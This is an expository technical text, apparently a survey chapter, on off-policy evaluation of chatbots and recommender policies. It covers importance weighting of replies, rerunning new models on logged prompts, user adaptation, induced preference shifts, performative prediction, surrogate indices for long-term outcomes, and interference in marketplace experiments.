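In Luo and colleagues' derivation, the reference model also produced the log. In practice, the reference model is often just the one that training started from. Meta's penalty kept the chatbot close to Llama 3 70B. This protects against errors in P[Love] only to the extent that Llama 3 70B writes like the models whose replies users had seen.

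The penalty also measures the total change in a policy, whether or not the change is harmful. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017, roughly the same as moving the help assistant from 20% to 28% long replies. A penalty strict enough to prevent the farewells would therefore also have blocked many useful changes. Han and colleagues suggest the more specific remedy of rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the reply a high score, which should still allow a goodbye to someone who is leaving.

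## Estimating a language model's value from logs

A developer may want to know how users would rate a new chatbot before releasing it. The log contains ratings of the old model's replies, so one option is inverse propensity scoring, treating each whole reply as one action. The importance weight of a reply is then the product, over all its tokens, of the new model's probability of the token divided by the old model's. If the new model gives every token of a 200-token reply a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. If every probability is 10% lower, the weight is less than one billionth.

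In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the ratios are independent, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared ratios. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the average squared weight over 200 tokens is 7.3, and 1,000 logged ratings are about as informative as 137 from a live test. If the ratios are instead 0.7 or 1.3, the average squared weight is 31 million, and no realistic log has enough ratings. Whole-reply weighting might work for a small update to a model, but not for a model that writes quite differently.

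Developers training language models usually avoid the product of token ratios by weighting each token separately, according to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026). This makes training steadier, but the separate ratios only approximate the true weight, so they do not give an unbiased estimate of a model's value. Per-decision weighting does not help either, because users rate a reply only once it is finished.

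*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured the problem on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. It tried to rank five policies using replies from one of them. The effective sample size was below 1% of the log, and self-normalised weights put 38% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get half right. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the share of correct pairs rose only to 47%. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but does not add replies like those the new policy would write. The token probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the logging policy, every weight should have been 1, yet the effective sample size was 26%.

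### Rerunning the new model on logged prompts

A chatbot's developer can run a new model on the logged prompts and see what it would have written without showing anyone the replies, whereas a hospital cannot go back and see how last year's patients would have responded to another drug. Generating the replies takes little compute, so the only thing missing is a person's judgement of each one.

Landesberg and Narayan had a language model score the new replies, then corrected its scores using a small set of more expensive ratings from GPT-5. The corrected scores put 94% of pairs in the right order on average. A doubly robust estimator that also used the weighted log did no better. The 94% figure measures how well one model's scores predict another's, so Meta's 0.95 correlation between predicted and live hearts is more direct evidence about people.

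The correction can fail when a new policy writes differently. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan detected this by getting expensive ratings for some of that policy's replies, a check they recommend for high-stakes decisions.

Rerunning works only for the first turn of a conversation. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the old model explains the rules, and the customer replies, "But I bought it in a sale." If the new model would have asked for the order number instead, the customer's reply would have been different. The developer then can't use the rest of the log to tell how the conversation would have gone, and needs a simulated user to continue it.

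*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of this kind, trained for agents that shop on a website, answer questions or play text games. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' true scores, compared with −0.61 for importance sampling. Most of these tests ranked only five policies, which the researchers made by mixing increasing numbers of random actions into one agent. Ranking different agents of similar quality would be harder, and none of the tests had agents interact with people.

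### Logged preferences

Some logs contain people's rankings of several replies to the same prompt. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, define a model's value as the probability that the first reply it samples is the one a person likes best in a list of $K$. Ordinary importance weighting would compare the two models' probabilities of producing the whole list in its exact order. They noticed that the order is unnecessary, because the person's ranking shows which reply would have won in any order. Their estimator is

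$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu(S_i)}{\nu_0(S_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a_i^*)}{\sum_{a\in S_i}\pi(a)},$$

where $S_i$ is the set of replies, $a_i^*$ is the favourite, and $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the new and old models' probabilities of producing that set in any order. If the new model gives the favourite a probability of 0.3 and the only other reply 0.1, it would put the favourite first 75% of the time. When a person ranks all seven possible replies, there are 5,040 orders but only one set, so the set's weight is exactly 1.

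The estimator assumes that a person's ranking depends on which replies are in the list, not on their order. It also needs a limited number of possible replies so that their probabilities can add up to 1. The researchers tested it on 500 prompts with seven existing replies each, using one small model, Phi-3, as the logging policy and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the target policies. Weighting by sets had the smallest error when lists had more than two replies, and ordinary weighting had the largest at every list length. A real chatbot can write far more than seven replies to a prompt, which makes the set weights as unstable as any other whole-reply weights.

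This definition of value also does not measure how good the replies are. A model whose replies are all excellent and equally popular scores 0.5 on lists of two, while a poor model can score higher if it usually samples the better of its two bad replies first.

### Matching new replies to judged ones

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine people's ratings of old replies with a judge model's scores for new ones. Let $\hat g$ be the judge's score and $g$ a person's rating. With $N$ new replies $\tilde z_j$ and $n$ old, rated replies $z_i$, the estimate is

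$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

The second term corrects for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge scores the help assistant's long replies 10 points too high and its short ones correctly. If 20% of the old replies were long, a plain average of the errors would subtract 2 points. But 80% of the new model's replies are long, so the right correction is 8 points.

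OTROPE finds the weights without token probabilities. It converts each prompt and reply into a numerical embedding of its meaning and uses optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance. Since the weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, the best solution matches each new reply to the nearest old one. An old reply's weight is the share of new replies matched to it, though in practice the algorithm smooths these matches. The new long replies would match old long replies, which would get 80% of the weight.

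For this to work, the old replies must cover the same region of the embedding space as the new ones, and the judge must make similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. The second condition could fail for two medical answers that differ only in the word "not". If the judge is accurate on all replies, poor matching does no harm.

The researchers estimated how often people would prefer a model's replies to those of a pool of opponents. These are the average errors when several small judge models voted on each comparison:

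| Target policy | Importance weights | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE | One large judge, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.159 |
| Claude and human writers | 0.263 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, though in the last two rows its error varied widely between repetitions. The first two columns use weights estimated by a classifier, because the models' token probabilities were unavailable.

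The results also depend on the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced it with word counts, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly higher than the doubly robust estimator's. With a different way of combining the judges, the same change reduced its error from 0.049 to 0.013. A developer who does not know the true win rate could not tell which combination to trust.

### Improving a text policy through broad strategies

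Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, avoid weighting whole texts by sorting them into a few categories, which they call action codes. Their method, PolicyLift, has three stages:

1. Train a model to assign each logged text to a code, so that the codes help to predict the outcome and each code appears in a wide range of contexts.
2. Estimate the average outcome of each code in each context, and choose the best code among those the old system used often enough.
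3. In live use, keep drawing texts from the old system until one has the chosen code.

If the codes for the help assistant were "short" and "long", PolicyLift would learn when to send a long reply. The old system writes a long reply 20% of the time, so getting one would take five draws on average.

The third stage ensures that the new texts within a code resemble the logged ones. A different generator could, for example, write long replies that are worse than those in the log. The researchers prove that, because of this resemblance, the value estimated for a choice of codes applies to the texts the policy sends, if the estimate is right and the service never stops drawing early. The proof assumes that the logged context includes every fact that influenced both the choice of text and the outcome, and that the old system sometimes uses the chosen code in that context. The service must also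 keep the old system running.

On a public benchmark of personalised film descriptions, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. The rewards came from a simulator trained on real users' responses. In a second test, on generated headlines, PolicyLift improved the reward by 0.048, but assigning codes at random improved it by 0.040, which was within the margin of error. The learned codes therefore mattered much less in that test. PolicyLift cannot use a strategy that the old system never tried, or pick the best text within a code.

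### When users choose the model

Many services let people choose among several models, and those choices can bias the ratings. If experts prefer one model and novices another, the experts' model can get better ratings even when the two are equally good. Long replies got better ratings for the same reason when staff sent them mostly to experts. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to compare models in this situation.

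Comparing ratings of the same reply to the same prompt does not remove the bias. If one model usually writes detailed answers, the logged ratings of detailed answers come mainly from people who chose that model, perhaps because they like detail. Other people might rate the same answers lower.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data. The first is the large log, in which people chose their own model. The second is a small experiment that assigns models at random and collects ratings. The third is a set of regenerated outputs, which the developer gets by running each model on stored prompts. Let $s(x,y)$ be the average rating of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ in the experiment. Their theorem states that the value of model $a$ on that prompt is

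$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big],$$

and averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value. If a short answer to some prompt averages 0.5 in the experiment, a long one averages 0.7, and reruns show that the model writes a long answer 90% of the time, its value on that prompt is 0.68.

The proof first shows that $s$ is a fair score. Random assignment makes the model independent of the person, and the model's reply depends only on the prompt and chance, so the people who rated a given reply are a fair sample of everyone who would send that prompt. The regenerated outputs then give the probability of each reply. The formula does not use the log, so the log would be unnecessary with enough data from the other two sources. It only reduces error when the experiment is small.

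The theorem needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random. | People who dislike their assigned model switch to another. |
| Regenerated replies follow the same distribution as live ones, and any of them could also have appeared in the experiment. | The live model used search results that nobody stored. |
| A person would rate the same reply to the same prompt equally in the log, the experiment and later use. | People are kinder to a model they chose themselves. |
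| Given the prompt and the model, the reply does not depend on unrecorded facts about the person. | The model remembers the person's earlier conversations. |
| The prompts in the experiment represent those of the people the service wants to serve. | Only free users take part. |

The fourth assumption limits the theorem to a single round. In a longer conversation, a person's second message reveals more about what they know and prefer, and the model's next reply depends on that message. The developer could treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt, but would then be testing each model on conversations that another model had begun.

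The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and random assignment already makes their average ratings unbiased. Regenerated outputs make the estimates more precise, since a rating of one model's reply can help predict the rating of a similar reply from another. The same reasoning would extend to a newer model if all its possible replies could also have appeared in the experiment. Two models rarely write the same long text, so in practice evaluating a newer model this way depends on a reward model that generalises from similar replies.

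Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of training that reward model. One test used 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems. A language model graded the summaries, and the researchers simulated four types of user and their choices of system. Each method then picked a system for each new article. The last column shows how much further its picks fell short of the ideal choice, compared with the best method in each of 48 settings:

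| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Extra shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Combined with the experiment, with a weight chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Log only | The only source of ratings | 2.8 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | 2.9 | 8.8% |
| Corrected log | A first estimate, which the experiment corrects | 3.2 | 7.9% |
| Pooled correction | A first estimate, which both sources correct | 4.4 | 24.0% |
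| Log features | Only to learn a compact description of each reply | 5.6 | 77.6% |

Pooling did best on average, but no method was best in every setting. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 from the experiment, the pooled method's picks fell short of the ideal by 0.0128 and the experiment-only method's by 0.0170. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment-only method's shortfall dropped to 0.0121, while the pooled method's stayed at 0.0128. These gaps are small. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its shortfall with 20 ratings was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one, a difference presumably due to chance.

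In a separate simulation with known true values, pooling the log with the experiment performed best in 12 of 24 settings, the experiment alone in five and the log alone in four. The log alone performed best only in settings where users' hidden preferences strongly influenced their choice of model. The simulated confounding evidently did little to change which system looked best, so this test provides little evidence about logs where confounding would change that.

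The best method also depended on what the reward measured. In a test on software repairs, the log features described each repair's size and focus. Using these features worked best when the reward depended only on such qualities and the researchers added the scores together. When the reward gave more weight to whether the repair worked, methods that used logged ratings did better.

Doubly robust correction also had mixed effects. On the news articles, it reduced the average error in the systems' estimated values from 0.048 to 0.039 for the log-only method, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 for the experiment-only method. With 20 systems assigned at random, each experimental rating has a weight of 20, so a correction based on a few hundred ratings is noisy. Jin and Syrgkanis advise developers to run a live randomised test to confirm any decision to deploy a model.

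## User adaptation, long-term effects and interference

Everyone whose response appears in a log was living with the old policy at the time. An estimate can be exactly right about that period and still be wrong about deployment, because people adjust to a new policy, its effects may take months to appear, and one person's gain may be another's loss. Let $V(\pi;\pi')$ be the average reward from using policy $\pi$ on people who have had time to get used to policy $\pi'$:

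$$V(\pi;\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\pi'}}\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,q_{\pi'}(x,a).$$

The contexts and average rewards have the subscript $\pi'$ because people's experience with $\pi'$ can change what they ask for and how they respond. Off-policy evaluation estimates $V(\pi;\pi_0)$, but the long-run value of deploying $\pi$ is $V(\pi;\pi)$.

Suppose the help assistant's customers tire of long replies. A short reply always satisfies 50% of them, and a long one satisfies a share $0.74-0.2s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the replies they have been getting that are long. Under the old policy, 20% of replies were long, so the log correctly shows that long replies satisfied 70% of customers.

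| Long replies under the new policy | Estimate from the log | Value once customers have adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.54 |

An A/B test lasting a few days would agree with the log, since its customers would still be used to short replies.

### Learned inattention to ads

People learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones and start noticing them again after seeing good ones. Google's engineers call these changes ads blindness and sightedness. Running an A/B test for several months gives the changes time to develop but does not isolate them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that the immediate effect of the new ads also drifts with the seasons and with other updates, often by more than the effect of learning. They found it basically impossible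 to correct for this drift with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

Their first design adds a post-period, in which both groups get the same ads after months of different treatment. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned during those months. The drawback is that the results arrive only after the treatment ends.

The second design tracks learning as it happens. Each day, the engineers draw a fresh group of browsers from a large pool that normally gets the old ads, A, and show this group the new ads, B, for that day only. Let $r_t(h,a)$ be the average response on day $t$ of people with a history of $h$ who now get $a$. The ordinary A/B difference then splits into two parts:

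$$r_t(B,B)-r_t(A,A)=\underbrace{r_t(A,B)-r_t(A,A)}_{\text{immediate effect}}+\underbrace{r_t(B,B)-r_t(A,B)}_{\text{learning}}.$$

For the policy of 80% long replies, the immediate effect is a gain of 12 points and the learned effect is a loss of 9.6, for a net gain of 2.4. A post-period with both groups back on 20% long replies would show less fatigue. The tired customers would be only 2.4 points less satisfied than the others, because they would now get few long replies.

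In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's search ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten. They attributed this change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The team also built a model to predict learning from short tests, but each data point required a study of about three months, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

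Results from other platforms also depend heavily on the outcome measured and the length of the test. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on the platform by only 6%, so people may learn to ignore ads rather than leave because of them. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months, according to *Evaluating for the long term*.

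### Do chatbot users adapt?

A change in a chatbot's log over time may mean that people have adapted or that different people have arrived. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. The average user's sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of tasks completed rose by at most 2%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because people who arrived later already behaved differently when they began.

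When new users change the mix of contexts, an analyst can correct an off-policy estimate by reweighting the log, if it already contains enough people like them. Reweighting can't correct for adaptation, because users who have adapted respond differently to the same reply in the same context, and the old log contains no examples of the new responses.

People's stable habits with one product are weak evidence that they would keep those habits with another. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled on ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as in a typical user's first sessions. These users chose to try the new model, so they may have been more willing to experiment than others. WildChat also over-represents heavy users.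 Hicke and Tomlinson found that its conversations most resembled those of Copilot's most active users, which is a reason for caution about training methods tested only on WildChat.

The direction of change also differs between studies. Copilot users tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their recorded use than in the first, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 300 people's donated chat histories, found that participants raised a wider range of topics and disclosed more kinds of personal data over time.

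Randomised experiments on longer use have found modest effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants used either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Six were still using the chatbot, and 26 were still playing the word games.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared kinds of voice and conversation over several weeks. Its weekly analysis found no clear effect of either on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were slightly lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than resulted from it.

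### Changes in taste

A recommender can increase approval by changing what people like. Suppose a reader approves of 40% of angry political articles at first and 80% after months of reading little else. A policy of showing such articles looks excellent when judged by the reader's later tastes. If $u_t$ is a person's tastes at time $t$, the action $a_t$ affects the next reward directly and all later rewards through the change in tastes, $u_{t+1}\sim T(u_t,a_t)$.

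*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating, before deployment, how a recommendation policy would change users' tastes. The method learns from past interactions how tastes respond to recommendations, then simulates how they would develop under the new policy. It compares the simulated tastes with a reference the designers consider safe, such as users' original tastes or those they would have developed under random recommendations. Training then penalises policies that earn approval mainly by moving tastes away from the reference. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty kept users' tastes closer to the reference, and the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly.

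Analysts have no direct record of real people's tastes to compare the estimates with. They have to infer tastes from choices using a model of how people choose, and they can check only whether that model predicts behaviour. Choosing which tastes to use as the reference is also a value judgement. A listener who has learned to enjoy jazz has moved away from their original tastes, but few people would want a music service to prevent that.

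### Performative prediction

People can also adapt deliberately. If the assistant hands angry customers to staff sooner, customers may learn to write angrily, although the log contains only sincere anger. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models that change the data they are meant to predict. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution of data $D(\theta)$, and its performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

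$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A performative optimum minimises this risk. A performatively stable point instead satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

so retraining on the data that the model itself produces would leave it unchanged.

Suppose the company displays a predicted wait of $\theta$ minutes for human staff, and long predictions discourage people from waiting, so the actual wait averages $30-0.5\,\theta$. If the first prediction is 30 and the company retrains each month on the latest waits, the next predictions are 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and they eventually settle at 20, where the prediction is correct and stable. If customers reacted three times as strongly, with an average wait of $30-1.5\,\theta$, a prediction of 14 would lead to 9, then 16.5, then 5.25, and the swings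 would keep growing.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, a general condition set out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ measures how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The example with $\varepsilon=0.5$ meets it, and the one with $\varepsilon=1.5$ does not.

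A stable policy can still be a poor one. In the example of customers who tire of long replies, a company that learns from its log will switch entirely to long replies. Their satisfaction rate in the next log will be 54%, still above the 50% for short ones, so retraining will change nothing. The policy's value will stay at 0.54, no better than that of the policy the company started with, although sending 60% long replies would yield 0.57. The company's estimates will look accurate because it is evaluating the policy on people who are used to it.

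*Performative Prediction* proves that every stable point is close to every optimum if the loss function curves sharply enough and people react weakly enough. When people react more strongly, this can fail badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to a single stable point that maximizes performative risk.

### Outcomes that arrive after the log ends

A company may care most about whether customers renew their subscriptions a year later. It can wait for that outcome under the old policy, but it wants to decide about the new policy after a few weeks. Suppose an old log now includes renewals:

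| Reply | Customers | Satisfied | Renewed, if satisfied | Renewed, if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 400 | 80% | 50% |
| Long | 200 | 140 | 70% | 40% |

Overall, 77% of satisfied customers and 49% of dissatisfied ones renewed. Athey, Chetty and colleagues' surrogate index converts short-term responses into a prediction of the long-term outcome using rates like these. The index is $\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,x]$, where $s$ is the short-term response and $Y$ is the long-term outcome. The analyst fits it to the old log and averages it over the people who got the new policy in a short experiment.

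If 66% of people in that experiment are satisfied when 80% of replies are long, the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise from 64.2% to 67.6%, but the true rate would be 61.8%. Long replies satisfy more people, but at each level of satisfaction they lower the renewal rate by 10 percentage points, perhaps because they take longer to read.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. First, the short experiment must have no confounding. Second, comparability requires the relation between short-term responses and the long-term outcome to be the same in the experiment as in the old log. Third, surrogacy requires the treatment to provide no further information about the long-term outcome once the short-term responses and the context are known. Surrogacy fails in the example because reply length affects renewal directly.

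Surrogacy can also fail when the policy has no direct effect on the long-term outcome. If loyal customers are both easier to please and more likely to renew, estimates from the log will overstate how much satisfaction itself raises renewals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that unobserved confounders like loyalty can make a policy that raises engagement but lowers retention appear to improve both, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

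Such reversals have occurred on real platforms. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a Facebook experiment that removed several measures of content quality from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active than other users. At YouTube, ranking "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower had reduced viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months viewing time had recovered and was rising relative to the comparison group.

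Most of the 26 experts at the workshop behind that account thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft found no test in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. This is good evidence about ordinary changes over a couple of months, but weaker evidence about effects over years. Platforms also usually stop tests that go badly at first, so they rarely see whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. The experts said reversals are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive charging in games.

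They also preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary logs. Few platforms have run enough long experiments for this, and chance differences between groups can bias the analysis. If the treatment group in a small experiment happens to contain a larger share of keen users, its early and late activity will both be higher, so the early and late effects will seem related even when the treatment did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and relate the early effect in one half to the late effect in the other. Even a good surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams optimize for it. For example, a company that targets activity on the seventh day could raise it by sending everyone a notification every seven days, even if long-term activity didn't improve.

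Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax the surrogacy assumption. They split the expected long-term reward into a part that the short-term responses explain and a remainder, $h$, that also depends on the action. Their estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[w(x_i,s_i)\big(Y_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\Big],\qquad w(x,s)=\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)},$$

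where $\hat h(x,\pi)$ is the average prediction under the new policy. The weight compares how often the two policies produce a short-term response, instead of how often they take an action. For the help assistant it is 1.22 for satisfied customers and 0.74 for dissatisfied ones, compared with ordinary weights of 4 and 0.25.

With $\hat h=0$ the estimate is 67.6%, the same as the surrogate index. If $\hat h$ correctly predicts that renewal is 10 points less likely after a long reply, the estimate becomes 61.8%, the correct value. The model only has to predict the difference between actions accurately for people with the same short-term response, not the renewal rates themselves. The estimator is also unbiased if surrogacy holds, whatever the model predicts. Inverse propensity scoring applied to the renewals would also give 61.8%, but with a standard error of 4 points. The new estimator's standard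 error is 1.7 points if the 10-point gap is known, and would be larger if the gap were estimated from the same log.

Saito and colleagues tested the method on a three-week experiment with about four million users of a music streaming service. They used signals from the first week, such as clicks and likes, to estimate streaming in the third week under three recommendation policies. Mean squared error was 9% to 15% larger with the doubly robust estimator than with the new method, and 11% to 19% larger with the surrogate approach. Three weeks is short for a study of long-term effects, and the researchers suggest testing longer outcomes.

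These methods also treat the policy as a single action with later consequences, but a new policy normally stays in place, so the customer would keep getting long replies all year. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) extends the approach to sequences of decisions by assuming that the final outcome does not depend on later actions once the early responses are known. This is plausible when the first weeks of treatment determine the course of a disease, but much less so for a chatbot that people use every day.

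Good surrogates for the long-term effects of chatbots are hard to find. Conversation length is doubtful because *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Stated preference may be no better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

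### Competition for the same rooms

Interference means that a person's reward depends on the actions taken for everyone, $r_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, instead of just $a_i$. Suppose a travel site has 100 rooms for a holiday weekend and 200 people who want one. The site shows a random half of them a message urging them to book quickly. Those who see it get 60 of the rooms, and the others get 40. The test suggests that the message raises the booking rate from 40% to 60%, and inverse propensity scoring on the same records gives 60% for showing it to everyone. But the message only shifted bookings from one group to the other. If everyone sees it, 200 people still compete for 100 rooms and the rate is 50%, the same as with no message.

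Airbnb has measured this bias in a real market. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel et al., 2025) studied an increase in the platform's fees. When only some listings become more expensive, some guests book a cheaper one nearby, so the comparison counts that booking twice, as a loss for the more expensive listings and a gain for the others. To measure the bias, the researchers grouped similar listings into clusters and ran two experiments at once. They assigned the fee to individual listings in a random quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest.

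Assigning listings individually gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Assigning whole clusters reduced the estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.28. The true bias is probably larger than this difference, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. Hosts copying each other is an unlikely cause of the bias, since only 21.3% of hosts looked at another listing in their own area in a month.

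This kind of bias is hard to detect when a change affects only some people. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the research, also tested new price suggestions, which hosts could ignore. Interference seemed to account for 54% of the estimated effect, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that share from zero.

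A switchback experiment applies one policy to the whole market at a time and switches policies at random between periods. It works poorly at Airbnb, where guests may search for weeks before booking and so encounter both policies. In two-sided randomisation, the new treatment applies only when both the buyer and the seller are in the treatment group, so it can't test changes that one side must experience as a whole, such as a new search algorithm.

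People also share advertisers' budgets and the models that learn from their behavior. Suppose an assistant tries unusual replies on half of its customers, lowering their satisfaction by 1 point, and a shared model uses the results to raise everyone's satisfaction by 2 points. The test shows a loss of 1 point, although the customers who got the unusual replies are 1 point better off than if nobody had received them. Training a separate model for each group would remove this bias, but each model would learn from only half the data, and *Evaluating for the long term* warns that such separation can make the test differ from the eventual launch.

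### Small changes around an equilibrium

Bottou and colleagues proposed a way to include some of these reactions in an estimate from logged data. They assume that a search engine changes its ad system so slowly that advertisers always have time to adjust their bids. The analyst then asks how a very small change in a setting $\theta$ would have altered revenue $R$ after that adjustment:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\sum_a\frac{\partial R}{\partial b_a}\,\frac{db_a}{d\theta}.$$

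The first term is the effect with all bids $b_a$ fixed, which ordinary off-policy evaluation can estimate. The sum is the effect of the advertisers' reactions. If raising a minimum price slightly would bring in $100 more a day at the current bids, but advertisers would then lower their bids enough to reduce revenue by $130 a day, revenue would fall by $30 a day overall.

To predict the reactions, the analyst first works out what a click is worth to each advertiser. An advertiser who has chosen the best bid gains nothing by changing it slightly, so

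$$v_a\,\frac{\partial C_a}{\partial b_a}=\frac{\partial P_a}{\partial b_a},$$

where $v_a$ is the worth of a click, $C_a$ the expected number of clicks and $P_a$ the expected payment. If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks and cost $6 more, a click must be worth 60 cents. The search engine cannot randomise bids to measure these slopes, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they made. It can randomise its own click predictions, however, which has the same effect on which ads appear because an ad's score is its bid times the prediction.

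Changing $\theta$ affects every advertiser's condition, and each advertiser's best bid also depends on the others' bids. Differentiating all the conditions gives linear equations that can be solved for the reactions $db_a/d\theta$. Bottou and colleagues suggest adding equations for users, whose willingness to click depends on the quality of the ads, but this would require separate experiments on how users respond.

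The method covers only small changes and active, rational advertisers. It misses companies that would start advertising under the new rules, and it cannot determine how much a click is worth to an advertiser who bids very high to win every auction. It also needs data from a system that has reached a steady state. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors, according to *Evaluating for the long term*. A chatbot whose model changes every few months may never reach a steady state.

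### What longer and clustered tests recover

| Effect of the new policy | Ordinary short A/B test | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and fatigue | Measures only the beginning | Months of treatment, with a second group drawn afresh each day |
| Changed tastes | Counts later approval as a gain | A longer test that also compares people's choices with their original tastes |
| Delayed outcomes | Ends too early | A longer test, or a surrogate checked against longer tests |
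| Competition for stock | Counts displaced bookings as gains | Random assignment of whole clusters or periods |
| A shared model | Lets both groups benefit from one group's data | Separate models, each trained on its own group's data |

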